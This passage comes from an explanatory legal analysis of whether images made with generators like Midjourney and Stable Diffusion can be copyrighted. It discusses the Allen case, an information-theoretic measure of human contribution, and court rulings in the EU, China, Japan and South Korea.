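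Judges have applied the same rule to architectural drawings. In 1990 the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that a home builder was not an author of the drawings for a house, even though he had given the draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and later approved the finished drawings. He was in a similar position to the woman who told programmers what her company's software should do, except that he had put something on paper.

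American law gives no credit for effort, so the 624 prompts do not help Allen merely because they took a long time. The government also treats the number as evidence against him, arguing that someone who controls a picture should not need hundreds of attempts to get it. That inference is hasty, because a portrait photographer may take 600 frames to get one she likes, and a poet may write a stanza 50 times. The relevant question is whether each attempt corrected the one before or was simply another random draw.

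Midjourney's instructions to users support the government better. In the documentation the Office consulted, the company advised people to concentrate on main concepts and write short, simple sentences. It warned that its system did not understand grammar or words as people do, and that someone who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a cake. It told users that anything they left out would be random. A company has little reason to understate how well its product follows instructions, so this is good evidence about the version that Allen used.

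The Office also had examples of prompts paired with the pictures they produced. One user asked for a happy white bunny with low ears against a rainbow background. In the four results, several bunnies had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced 12 pitchers that differed in shape, shade of green and eye colour. Kris Kashtanova's prompt for an elderly woman in a *Star Trek* spaceship produced a picture of a woman in a generic science-fiction setting, and she was not elderly.

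These examples show that short prompts leave most of a picture open and that Midjourney sometimes ignored explicit requests. But they come from other people's work, and a much longer prompt by a practised user might determine more of the picture. Allen is in a weak position to argue this because he has not shown his prompts, and the law presumes that an agency's decision is valid until the challenger proves otherwise. The government also notes that he never claimed to have specified the number of people, the kinds or colours of their dresses, the background or where the light comes from.

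In his motion, he makes the more modest claim that at least some of the work reflects his creative decisions. That may be true, but the natural result would then be a copyright in those parts of the picture, which would be wider than the one the Office offered him and narrower than the one he applied for.

### Accidents and adoption

For the parts he did not specify, Allen also argues that artists have always profited from luck and can adopt a lucky result as their own. The legal source is *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 decision by the federal appeals court in New York about mezzotints, a kind of engraving, of old paintings that were no longer under copyright. The court held that the engravers had copyright in their own versions, and suggested that this would be so even if the differences from the paintings were accidental. An engraver's bad eyesight, or a clap of thunder that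 made him jump, might produce a variation that he could then adopt and protect.

The government replies that another judge has described the passage about thunder as dictum, a remark that was not needed to decide the case and so does not bind later courts. It also argues that the engraver in the example made the slip with his own hand, so adopting it is different from becoming the author of what someone or something else made. Allen accepts in his motion that choosing a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

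Allen's case falls between those of the engraver startled by a thunderclap and the collector who finds a shell. The shell would have existed without the collector, but Allen's picture would not exist if he had not asked for it. In that respect he resembles the engraver. However, the engraver cut the rest of the plate himself, so his accident was one mark within a work he had otherwise made. In Allen's Midjourney picture, the unplanned part includes the figures, the hall and the light. Adoption is a much less convincing basis for authorship when the accident accounts for nearly everything than when it falls inside something a person has made.

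The same distinction helps with Jackson Pollock, whom defenders of generated art often cite because he could not predict exactly where his dripped paint would land. The U.S. Copyright Office answered in its January 2025 report that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own movements. The physical movement should not matter much, given what the government concedes about Sarony. But Pollock's placement of each layer was a choice about expression, and it is visible on the canvas.

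Allen also cited a photography case, *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), to show that chance does not prevent copyright. Under that decision, however, the copyright may not cover the parts of a picture that the photographer found by chance. Harney had photographed a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders outside a Boston church, and Sony later staged a similar scene. The federal appeals court in Boston held that Harney's copyright did not cover the piggyback pose, the clothes, the things they carried or the church against the blue sky, because he had captured these things but had not created them.

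### The offer to register his edits

Allen turned down the Office's offer to register only his own changes to the Midjourney image, although the examiner had written that those changes added "new creative authorship." In his appeal to the Review Board, he called the disclaimer requirement "troubling." The Board told him in 2023 that he could still file a new application and explain why his changes were creative enough.

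Such a registration might be more useful than it sounds. Anyone who copied the finished picture exactly would also copy the Photoshop changes, so Allen could probably sue over those changes if they were more than trivial. He could not stop somebody from imitating the hall, the figures or the lighting, which are nearly identical in the generated image and the final one. The dispute is therefore mostly about imitations, and about whether he may call himself the author of the picture people saw at the fair.

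### What the Colorado court can decide

Allen filed his last reply on 27 February 2026, completing the arguments before Judge William J. Martinez. The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of the year. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending at the end of May, as did Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) on 7 July. Law360's page lists no ruling.

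Martinez may consider only the record the Office had, and he must uphold its findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. He decides for himself what the Copyright Act means, since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies on such questions. The government says that even if he rules for Allen, he can only send the application back for another look and cannot order the Office to register the picture.

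A ruling for the Office could be narrow too. Martinez cannot avoid the question of authorship, because Allen had to disclaim Midjourney's image only if it was not his own work. But he could hold that Allen, who kept his prompts secret, gave the Office no good reason to think that he had determined the image. That would leave open how to treat a user who produces a full log.

### Measuring how much a person contributed

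Both sides argue about how much of the picture Allen determined, but neither has a unit for measuring it. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) propose one for text in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*. They use the bit, a unit from information theory, the mathematics of how much a receiver learns from a message. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The less probable a text is, the more bits it contains.

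Let *y* be the text that a model returns and *x* what the person typed. The calculation has three parts:

- *I*(*y*) = −log₂ *p*(*y*), the information in the text if the model had received no request.
- *I*(*y*|*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*y*|*x*), the information left once the model has the person's input.
- *φ* = (*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*)) / *I*(*y*), the share that the input accounts for.

The model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, as in the memorisation tests on books. Suppose a short paragraph has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰ without a prompt and 1 in 2²⁴⁰ with one. The paragraph contains 300 bits and the prompt removes 60 of them, so the person's contribution is 60/300, or 20 per cent.

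Xie and colleagues tested the measure on 2,000 each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They asked language models to polish the full text, or to write a new one from a summary, a title or, except for poems, only the subject. The scores fell in that order, as they should. Changing the style of the news articles, for instance from formal to informal, made little difference to the scores.

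They also asked three people to judge which text in each of 1,500 pairs had more human contribution. The measure agreed with the human judgments in 95.93 per cent of the pairs, but they had included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. Most disagreements came where the gap was below 0.2, and lawsuits tend to be about close cases. In real conversations with ChatGPT, their example of an editing request scored 92.86 per cent and their example of a creative writing request scored 16.14 per cent.

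A variant estimates the least a person must have contributed for a model to plausibly produce the text, without needing the person's input. It agreed with the human judges on 92.87 per cent of the same pairs. This version might appeal to an examiner at the Copyright Office, who rarely sees a prompt. However, its scores can fall below zero, which Xie and colleagues take to mean that the text needed little or no human contribution.

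They warn against treating information as creativity or authorship, which is important for copyright because a user who pastes in somebody else's poem and asks for light polishing would get a high score, although she wrote none of the poem. So would a user who typed in the names and numbers from Rural's telephone directory. The measure also does not count choosing among results or later editing, the contributions the Office is most willing to register. It applies only to text, so it cannot score Allen's picture directly.

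### Allen's choices in bits

We can still roughly calculate how much information a user supplies by choosing a picture. Choosing one of four equally likely candidates answers two yes-or-no questions, so it supplies at most 2 bits. If Allen made such a choice in each of 624 rounds, he supplied at most 1,248 bits. Letting him reject all four as a fifth option raises the limit to about 1,450.

The prompt adds more information. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly 1 bit per letter, because so much of it is predictable. Allen's prompts are secret, but a prompt of 100 words would have about 600 characters, or about 600 bits of information. A compressed picture file of 1 megabyte holds 8 million bits.

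| Item | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, if each one shaped the next round | One of four, 624 times | 1,248 |
| Choices, if no round affected another | One of 2,496 pictures | about 11 |
| Final prompt | 100 words | about 600 |
| Picture file | 1 megabyte | 8,000,000 |

Even with the larger figure for his choices, Allen's total is 1,848 bits, or about 0.02 per cent of the file. If he had written an entirely new 100-word prompt every time, the prompts would total about 374,000 bits, still less than 5 per cent of the file.

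The two figures for his choices reflect a disagreement about how he worked. The government says there is no sign that the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one. If every round started afresh, he only picked one picture from 2,496, which is about 11 bits of information. But the government also says he used the variations feature, which carries over the composition of the chosen picture, so some of his earlier choices may survive in the result even if his earlier prompts do not. The true number is between 11 and 1,248 bits, depending on how often he worked from a chosen picture and how often he started again.

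The denominator in this calculation, which seems to favour the government, is open to objection. Most of those 8 million bits record fine texture that no viewer would miss, and the same picture saved in another format might take up ten times as much space. Midjourney could also regenerate a nearly identical picture from the prompt, the settings and the seed, which is a whole number below about 4.3 billion and takes 32 bits. By this reckoning, picking out one of the pictures the model can produce takes about 632 bits, and the user's prompt supplies 600 of them, or 95 per cent.

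So a user who wrote one 100-word prompt contributed either less than 0.01 per cent of the picture or nearly all of it, depending on whether the model's weights count as part of what had to be determined. Arithmetic cannot settle that, because it is the question Allen and the Office are arguing about.

### The photographer's few bits

Photography shows the limits of counting bits more clearly. A photographer taking a portrait in a room five metres square can put the camera anywhere up to two metres high, which gives about 50,000 positions to the nearest 10 centimetres, or 16 bits. Pointing it to the nearest 10 degrees adds 9 bits. Choosing among 20 focal lengths, 20 apertures and 20 shutter speeds adds 13, and picking one moment out of a thousand adds 10. Her choices total about 48 bits, while the camera records millions.

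American courts readily recognize a photographer's copyright. Any minimum number of bits of human input high enough to exclude Allen would also exclude most photographers, and one low enough to include them would include almost anyone who has typed a sentence into an image generator. Allen can reasonably argue that the Copyright Office does not apply a quantitative test to photographs.

But his 600 bits differ in kind from her 48. When the photographer moves the camera a metre to the left, the viewpoint in the picture moves with it. She decides a particular feature of the image and can see the effect before she presses the button. The word "Renaissance" in a prompt carries information because it rules out an enormous number of pictures, but it leaves an enormous number of others, and Midjourney determines which of them the user gets. A prompt can therefore narrow the possibilities a great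 deal without deciding any single line in the picture.

### Which choices show in the picture

Changing one decision while keeping the others fixed is a more useful test of control than counting bits. If only the matching feature of the picture changes, the person controls that feature. If a user replaces "low ears" with "high ears" and the ears stay the same while the floor and the lighting change, she does not control the ears. The user does not need to understand the model's weights, just as a photographer does not need to understand the chemistry of film.

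Allen could have gathered this kind of evidence by fixing the seed and showing the court how his hall changed when he altered the words for its composition or light. That would be much more persuasive than the number 624, although he would have to reveal how he made the image.

One weakness of the test is that control is never complete. A watercolourist cannot dictate how a wet wash will dry, and a film director does not decide every gesture an actor makes. Copyright requires only a small amount of creativity, so Allen's supporters can argue that controlling a few features should be enough. It should be, but only for a copyright in those features. Harney's framing of his photograph gave him no rights in the father's pose, and by the same logic a user who controls only the camera angle in a generated picture would have no rights in the costumes.

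This also suggests that the Office's rule on prompts is too broad as a permanent principle. The rule rests on the premise that prompts do not control expression closely, which was well supported for the Midjourney of 2022, but prompts could do so in other systems. A user who writes 2,000 words fixing the position, pose and colour of every figure, and gets what she described, has done something close to what the mapmaker in the Third Circuit case did when he directed his printer in specific detail. The Office acknowledges this by limiting its conclusion to the technology then available. Courts in China have already accepted prompts and settings as sufficient in some cases.

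### What newer controls change

The government distinguished the version of Midjourney that Allen used from newer models that edit a picture step by step. It said that in 2022 he could only accept an entire image or reject it and try again. With a newer tool, a user can ask it to make the dress on the left red and leave everything else unchanged.

A single instruction to make a cloth red is still only an idea, since the model chooses the exact shade and how the cloth folds. Fifty such instructions, each aimed at a particular element and leaving the earlier results in place, begin to look like selection and arrangement, because the user has decided which elements stay, where they go and how they relate to one another. She also has a record of those decisions, which Allen did not provide.

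Regional edits give the user more control still, because she chooses which part of the picture to replace. In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office discussed a Midjourney feature of this kind and accepted that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control the selection and placement of individual elements. Whether the result is creative enough depends on the case. The Office took the same approach when it registered Keirsey's work.

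Keirsey's picture is a good check on the bit calculation. Marking a rectangle on a 32-by-32 grid takes about 18 bits, a ten-word instruction about 60, and a choice among four replacements 2. At 80 bits each, his 35 edits come to 2,800 bits. That is not much more than the most generous estimate for Allen, 1,848 bits, and both are tiny fractions of a picture file. Yet the Office registered Keirsey's arrangement and refused Allen's claim to his whole picture. The two claims differed in scope, but the more important difference is that Keirsey tied each choice to a place in the picture.

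A user has the clearest claim to authorship when she supplies a reference image she drew herself, because viewers can compare the drawing with the output and see which lines remain. If she took the image from someone else, it gives her no claim and may make her an infringer. It is less clear whether a sketch that only suggests a layout supports a claim. The home builder's thumbnail sketch did not make him an author of the floor plan, but Kashtanova's drawing of a masked face with roses supported a registration because its outlines remained visible in the finished picture.

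### Who people think deserves the copyright

Members of the public seem more willing than the Copyright Office to credit the user. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles ran an art competition with 432 participants, some of whom generated pictures while others judged them. Participants most often named the user as the author and owner, along with the artists whose works were used to train the model. They thought that making the pictures took creativity and effort but not skill.

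The answer also depends on how people describe the machine. Epstein and colleagues, in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), found that describing an AI system as a tool or as an agent changed how people divided credit. Allen's lawyers treat Midjourney as a tool when they compare it to a camera, and the government's lawyers treat it as an agent when they compare it to a commissioned artist, so each side's comparison may itself be persuasive.

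None of this binds judges, who have to apply the statute, though it may interest legislators asked to change it. Participants in the competition rated their own pictures higher than other people's for quality, creativity and effort, particularly when prize money depended on the ratings. Courts that ask users how much of a picture they determined should therefore expect them to overstate it, and have good reason to ask for the prompts and intermediate files as well.

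## How courts and offices in Europe and Asia draw the line

Courts in Prague, Munich and several Chinese cities have already ruled on claims of copyright in pictures made with an image generator, while Allen is still waiting for such a ruling in the United States. The courts that have ruled all look for a human contribution but differ over how much the user must have decided. Several claimants lost because they could not prove what they had done.

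### Free and creative choices

EU directives set out what a copyright owner can forbid, but they don't define what counts as a work. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national judges, has developed a definition case by case. The court holds that a work is original if it is its author's own intellectual creation.

The phrase "author's own intellectual creation" became a general test in *Infopaq* (2009). A Danish company scanned newspapers for its clients and printed each keyword with the five words on either side of it. The EU Court of Justice held that copying even 11 words could infringe copyright if they expressed the journalist's own intellectual creation. Copyright doesn't protect single words, but a writer can be creative in choosing, ordering and combining them.

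Two years later, in *Painer*, the Court explained how a photographer meets the test. Eva-Maria Painer had taken portraits of a child, Natascha Kampusch, who was later kidnapped, and newspapers published them without permission. The Court said that a portrait photographer can choose the background, pose and lighting before the shot, then the framing and angle, and afterwards the developing technique or software. Such free and creative choices give the picture her "personal touch". The list is close to the U.S. Supreme Court's list for Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde. Many of these choices come before the picture exists, but a viewer can see their effects in it.

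American judges look for a minimum of creativity and European judges look for the author's personality, but the difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. Wolters Kluwer's *Reconstructing the Author, Not Re-Privatising the Text* describes the European idea of a work as mainly based on personality, though it adds that this does not necessarily set a high threshold.

### Whether judges look at the process or the result

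In a case about dining tables, a Swedish appeal court asked the CJEU whether judges should concentrate on the creative process and on the author's own explanation of her choices (EUR-Lex, 2023). This question matters a great deal for generated pictures. The CJEU joined the case to a German one about modular shelving.

The Court answered on 4 December 2025. Its press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), explains that an author's intentions are ideas, so they count only as far as she has expressed them in the work. Choices dictated by technical constraints do not count, nor do free choices that fail to give the object a unique appearance bearing the author's imprint. Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art?* quotes the paragraph under which judges may consider the creative process if the object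 itself expresses it, but may not base their decision decisively on it. Judges also cannot presume creativity and, according to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), must look for the creative choices in the object's shape.

The case concerned furniture, but the Court said that the same requirements apply to every kind of work. Someone who wrote 600 prompts would therefore have to point to features of the picture that express her choices.

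The rule works well for a table, because somebody certainly designed it. A generated picture is full of details that look like an artist's decisions, but you can't tell from the picture whether the user or the model made them. Wolters Kluwer therefore argues that people who use AI should have to disclose more about how they worked. That seems right, and it is compatible with the Court's ruling, because a court can still look at the result to identify features that might be creative, then use the record of the process to determine whose they are.

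### An editor who tried to add nothing of his own

*Originality in Thin Spaces* (Diaconiță, 2026) recounts a case that the CJEU considered in March 2026, involving an author with very little room to choose. Dan Slușanschi, a Romanian professor, had reconstructed the Latin text of Prince Dimitrie Cantemir's eighteenth-century history of the Ottoman court from a manuscript, correcting and replacing words where the text made no sense. After his death, a foundation published the reconstruction and mentioned him only in footnotes. It argued that an editor who is trying to restore someone else's words makes no free choices, but the Court accepted that a critical edition of this kind can be a work under copyright law.

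Diaconiță argues that if an editor's personality can survive in an edition where he was trying to suppress it, a person's can also survive when they select and refine what a model produces. He also argues that EU law has no second-class copyright, so a work made under tight constraints gets the same protection as any other.

The comparison suits a user who decides, sentence by sentence, what to keep in a generated text, as Slușanschi did with each doubtful word. It is less helpful to someone who only writes a prompt, since the model then generates the wording. The absence of a second-class copyright also matters less than it might appear, because under the furniture ruling a copyist infringes only by reproducing creative elements in a recognisable way. A user who contributed two features of a picture can sue over those two, which is roughly what an American court would mean by "thin" protection.

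### A contract-signing picture in Prague

The first Czech ruling concerned an image made from a single simple prompt. The claimant asked an image generator for two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting in Prague, with only their hands showing. He sent the picture to a Prague law firm, which put it on its website without his consent. According to Bird & Bird's *Czech Court denies copyright Protection of AI-Generated Work in First Ever Ruling*, he asked the Prague Municipal Court to confirm that he was the author and to stop the firm from using it.

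The claimant lost in October 2023, mainly for lack of evidence. Both sides agreed that AI had generated the picture, but the court wanted proof of who had given the instructions and which prompt had led to this image. He offered only his own statement.

The court then went further than it needed to. It said that a picture generated by AI, and not created personally by the claimant, cannot in principle have copyright, and that a prompt is at most a theme or an idea. Fučík (2024), in *Artificial intelligence cannot create an author's work, the court stated*, reports that nobody appealed, so the judgment is final. But it is a brief ruling by one court, and its broad statement about AI pictures is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's approach, under which judges must look for the choices in a particular work and cannot reject a whole technique. Bird & Bird leave open whether a detailed prompt would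 change the result.

### Three logos in Munich

A German judge looked much more closely at what a user had typed. The Munich District Court, which ranks below the regional court that ruled against OpenAI and Suno, decided the case on 13 February 2026. According to the court's *On the copyright protection of products created using generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the claimant had generated three logos and put them on his website, and an acquaintance copied them onto his own site. The two had argued about whether AI images have copyright, and the claimant had warned that he would sue. The judge suspected that they were litigating partly out of academic interest, but accepted that they also had a real dispute.

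The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who carves a statue step by step and checks each stage against the figure in his mind. The defendant replied that a user only commissions the picture, and that not even the developers can predict what the model will return.

The judge accepted that prompting can lead to copyright, even when the user shapes the picture gradually over many instructions. But the creative elements in the prompts must "dominate the output" so much that the whole object counts as the user's own creation. Picking one result from several is not enough by itself, and neither the time spent nor a paid subscription matters. The claimant has to prove his creative contribution.

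All three logos failed:

- For a laptop with a floating law book, the claimant had written two lines asking for something "simple but unusual".
- For an envelope in front of a building with columns, he had written and tested a prompt of 1,700 characters. It called for a modern, minimal and original design, and it let the model represent alerts by waves, rays or unfolding shapes. It specified one exact shade of navy and invited the model to add other colours.
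- For a handshake combined with a bell, he chose one of four suggestions and then kept correcting it. He asked for a darker hand in a suit sleeve and a lighter one without a sleeve, to represent diversity. Later he wanted the lighter hand to be more feminine and the bell to look more artistic.

The judge thought the long prompt was no different from a written order to a human designer. He considered the changes to the handshake mostly technical or open-ended, and thought they had at most a minor influence on features the model had already formed.

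This is convincing for the first two logos, but the third is a closer case. The contrast between the hands is a particular feature, chosen for a reason and visible to anyone looking at the logo. It may have been too slight or too familiar an idea to earn copyright. But asking whether the prompts dominated the whole logo is stricter than the CJEU's approach, which allowed that 11 words of a newspaper article might be enough. A later court could accept the Munich judge's reasoning about vague instructions and still recognise copyright in one feature of an output.

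Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author?* defends the judgment by comparing the logos with Gerhard Richter's window in Cologne Cathedral. A computer arranged the window's 11,263 squares of glass partly at random, but Richter chose 72 colours to match the medieval windows and specified how the patterns should mirror one another. He also changed shapes by hand where they happened to look like numbers or faces. In 2025 a Cologne appeal court treated the window as undisputedly protected.

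That ruling is poor evidence of how German judges treat computer-aided art because nobody disputed the point, but the comparison is still useful. Richter designed a scheme and had the squares filled in at random, whereas the claimant in Munich asked for a logo on a theme and left both the scheme and its execution to the model.

Based on the case, German lawyers at Taylor Wessing expect that everyday use of generators will generally produce nothing protected by copyright, and they suggest trade mark or design law as alternatives (*Once again no copyright protection for AI-generated output*, 2026). They advise people who really use AI as a tool to document their prompts and instructions.

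### What the EU institutions have said

The CJEU has not yet decided who, if anyone, owns an AI-generated picture or text. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered to the court in November, concerns Google's Gemini chatbot, but it covers training and the rights of press publishers, not ownership of the chatbot's answers.

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution of 10 March, states that EU copyright law remains grounded in human authorship. It says that content fully generated by AI which does not meet the established criteria should stay ineligible for copyright, and calls for its public domain status to be "clearly determined". This does not resolve the difficult cases, because people disagree about which pictures meet the criteria. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative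 resolution on copyright* (2026) responds to the requests on licensing, transparency and labelling, but not to the one about fully AI-generated content.

### Li v. Liu

Chinese courts have been more willing to find an author. China's Copyright Law protects original intellectual achievements in literature, art and science that people can express in some form. By 2020, courts in Beijing and Shenzhen had accepted that texts written with AI assistance could qualify for protection, according to *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

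The Beijing Internet Court gave the first ruling on a generated picture, *Li v Liu*, on 27 November 2023. Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and had posted it online. Liu, a blogger, used it to illustrate a poem. She argued that she had found the picture through a web search, had no commercial purpose, and was too ill to pay much. She also argued that AI pictures are cheap. The court ordered her to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

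Li had used roughly 150 prompts, including negative prompts, which list what the model should leave out, and had set technical parameters. After the first result, he changed the weight of an add-on model, then the random seed, and finally the prompt, to which he added words such as "shy" and "elegant". The judges held that the picture reflected his intellectual input and personal expression, and Lin (2025), in *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China*, notes that they classed it as a work of fine art.

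The judges also considered the comparison with a commissioned artist, which the American government uses against Allen. A human painter has free will and decides the lines and colours, so she is normally the author. The judges treated the model as Li's tool, not as another author, because it has no free will and is not a legal person. RADII's *Beijing Court Rules AI-Generated Image Qualifies for Copyright Protection* reports that they also rejected the model's designers as owners, because the designers took no part in producing the picture. CMS's *China* adds that Li had to label the picture with the AI technology he had used.

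The argument about free will explains why Stable Diffusion cannot be the author, but it does not follow that Li is. Nature has no free will either, and the American court that refused copyright in a wildflower garden did not credit the gardener with the shape of the flowers. Li's sequence of controlled changes supports his claim better, and it is close to the test of varying one decision while holding the others fixed. But he also altered the seed, which has no intelligible relation to any feature of the picture, and the word "elegant" leaves much to the model.

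### A floating half-heart

A court in Changshu, in eastern China, followed the same approach in a case about a picture of half a heart floating on water, with its reflection completing the shape. The author had generated the picture in Midjourney, revised his prompts, and edited the result in Photoshop. He sued a Hangzhou company and a property developer. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the court found the picture eligible for copyright.

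His rights were narrow, however. The defendants had also built a real half-heart on the water, and the court held that this took only his idea. An American court would probably have agreed about the structure but would have differed over the picture, since the Copyright Office would have registered only his Photoshop edits.

### Rulings against users who could not show their work

In 2025 two Chinese courts refused copyright protection for AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair. The claimant had generated three pictures and said that the defendants' chairs copied them. The court in Zhangjiagang ruled against him on 19 March. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the judges distinguished pictures that people create with AI as a tool from those that AI mostly generates by itself, and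 put the chair pictures in the second group. An appeal court in Suzhou upheld the result.

The claimant could not produce the same pictures again, even with almost identical prompts. PYMNTS reports that this counted against him, along with the thin evidence that he had made creative choices. Being unable to repeat a picture is a weak argument against copyright by itself. A street photographer cannot repeat her picture either, and a Midjourney user may fail because the company has since changed its model. The claimant's lack of original records to use as evidence instead hurt him more.

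The Beijing Internet Court, which had decided for Li, also ruled on a picture of a cat pendant. According to the National Law Review's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (2025), it held that AI pictures can have copyright, but that claimants must explain their creative thinking, their instructions, and how they selected and modified the results. This claimant had kept no generation records, and the court rejected the after-the-fact simulation he offered. He lost at trial and on appeal. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright* adds that the court urged AI companies to make the process easier to trace.

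A simulation made for a lawsuit shows only that certain choices could have led to a similar picture, not that the claimant made those choices at the time. The ruling is therefore sensible, but it favours people who expect a dispute. Illustrators rarely save every rejected sketch, although they usually have some drafts or layered files.

### Whether Chinese courts have become stricter

Chinese courts have become stricter about proof, but there is little sign that they have abandoned the principle of *Li v. Liu*. In September 2025, the National Law Review reported that the Beijing Internet Court had included that case in a list of typical cases. The court publicised its refusal over the cat pendant the same month. Both claimants who lost in 2025 had poor evidence, so neither ruling shows how a court would treat a user with Li's prompts and a complete log.

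A criminal case also suggests that Chinese courts are not becoming stricter in general. Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying* reports that a court in Guangzhou convicted two people who had recorded and resold more than 1,700 dramas made with AI tools. The defendants argued that the dramas were unprotected automated output. The court disagreed because the makers had supplied scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts. The scripts make this an easier case than Li's, since copyright protects a script written by a person anyway.

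In November 2025 a Shanghai court considered whether prompts themselves have copyright. China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) describes six sets of English Midjourney prompts for jellyfish, mushrooms and koi in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha. The court held that the prompts were not works. Sookman's *Copyright in AI prompts* (2026) interprets the ruling as leaving open the possibility that more elaborate prompts could qualify. The decision is consistent with *Li v. Liu*, because a list of instructions can be too plain to count as literature and still help to determine a picture. But the court treated short prompts as ideas, which makes it harder to argue that a picture is the user's expression merely because she wrote the prompts.

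In May, *China Advances Legal Framework for AI Content and Data Ownership* (Miller, 2026) reported that China's Supreme People's Court was preparing rules on AI-generated content. The court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes on 7 September, but it did not resolve whether such content can have copyright, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). Chinese judges do not have to follow each other's decisions the way American judges must follow those of appeals courts, so results may keep varying from city to city.

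### Japan

Japan's Copyright Act defines a work as a creative expression of thoughts or sentiments. Officials take this to mean that a person who uses AI as a tool is the author if she intended to create something and made a creative contribution. In March 2024 a committee advising the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government body responsible for copyright, published *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, which sets out how to judge that contribution:

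- **Instructions.** Detailed instructions that describe the expression count in the user's favour. A long prompt that gives only ideas does not.
- **Attempts.** The number of attempts has no weight by itself. A user who checks each result and revises her instructions in response may have a claim.
- **Selection.** Choosing among results is not enough alone, though it can matter in combination with the other factors.

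The committee added that a person normally has copyright in whatever she creatively adds or changes after generation. The Munich claimant's 1,700-character prompt would probably have failed in Japan too, since most of it described a style and a purpose. Li's revisions would have had a better chance.

In November 2025, police in Chiba, east of Tokyo, referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors on suspicion of using another person's AI-generated picture without permission as the cover of a book he was selling. The picture's maker, who had used Stable Diffusion, told the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* that he had entered more than 20,000 prompts. Under the committee's guidance, the number of prompts alone does not decide whether a picture is protected, so the police must have thought that the content of his instructions, or the way he revised them, amounted to a creative contribution. The referral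 reflects the investigators' view and sets no precedent for the courts.

### South Korea

South Korea's Copyright Act defines a work as a creative production that expresses human thoughts or emotions. In June 2025 the culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission, which registers works, published a guide to registering works made with generative AI. The guide separates mere AI output, which nobody can register, from works to which a person has contributed creatively. Applicants can register much the same things as in the United States, namely what they creatively added or changed, a creative selection and arrangement of generated material, or their own earlier work where it remains visible in the output.

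At the end of 2023, the Korea Copyright Commission registered *AI Suro's Wife*, a short film whose makers had used AI for the pictures, voices and music, as a compilation. This protects the makers if someone copies the film's selection and sequence of material, but not if someone takes a single generated frame.

### One picture under four tests

Suppose three people want a poster of a weasel on its first day of high school. One types that phrase and takes the first result. Another writes 150 prompts, changing one thing at a time and keeping a full log, and chooses one picture. The third does the same, then repaints the weasel's face and draws a row of lockers by hand. The table gives the likely outcome for each person if a rival copies their poster. Only the predictions for the single prompt are fairly safe everywhere.

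| What the user did | United States | European Union | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | No copyright | No copyright | Probably no copyright | No copyright |
| Many prompts plus selection | No copyright under the Copyright Office's current rule | Copyright only if her prompts fixed the picture's creative features | Probably copyright in the whole picture, given the log | Possible, if her prompts described the expression and she revised them against the results |
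| Many prompts plus manual edits | Copyright in the face and lockers | Copyright in the face and lockers, and in more if her prompts fixed it | Probably copyright in the whole picture | Copyright in the face and lockers, and possibly in more |

Every system gives some copyright protection to manual edits, provided they are creative. The systems differ most on whether to protect the work of someone who writes 150 prompts but never edits the picture.

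### Choices before generation and choices in the result

Someone who generates a picture with a model makes all her decisions, apart from the final selection, before the model returns the picture she keeps. The Beijing judges counted such decisions as creative input in themselves. They concluded from Li's prompts and settings that he had exercised judgment, and attributed the whole picture to him without matching each decision to a feature of it. European judges have to find the author's creative choices in the finished work, and the US Copyright Office applies a similar test when it looks for expression that the user determined.

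The Munich claimant might well have won in Beijing, because he had saved his prompts for the handshake logo and revised it repeatedly. Li would probably have lost in Munich, where the court would have seen the prompts "shy" and "elegant" as much like the request for a more artistic bell.

Timing alone does not explain the disagreement, since Painer's choices of background and lighting count in Europe even though she made them before she pressed the shutter. They count because they determined something that viewers can see. If a prompt specifies the position of every locker and the image follows it, the prompt should count for the same reason. The Japanese committee comes close to this position by giving weight to instructions that describe expression but not to those that give only ideas.

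The European approach fits the purpose of copyright better, because a user should not own details that she never decided. In practice, though, a judge who sees only the finished picture cannot tell a prompted detail from a random one, and so needs the same logs that the Beijing court now demands. The claimant in Prague and the owner of the cat pendant lost for nearly the same reason, although the Prague court doubted that a generated picture could ever have copyright and the other court accepted that it could.

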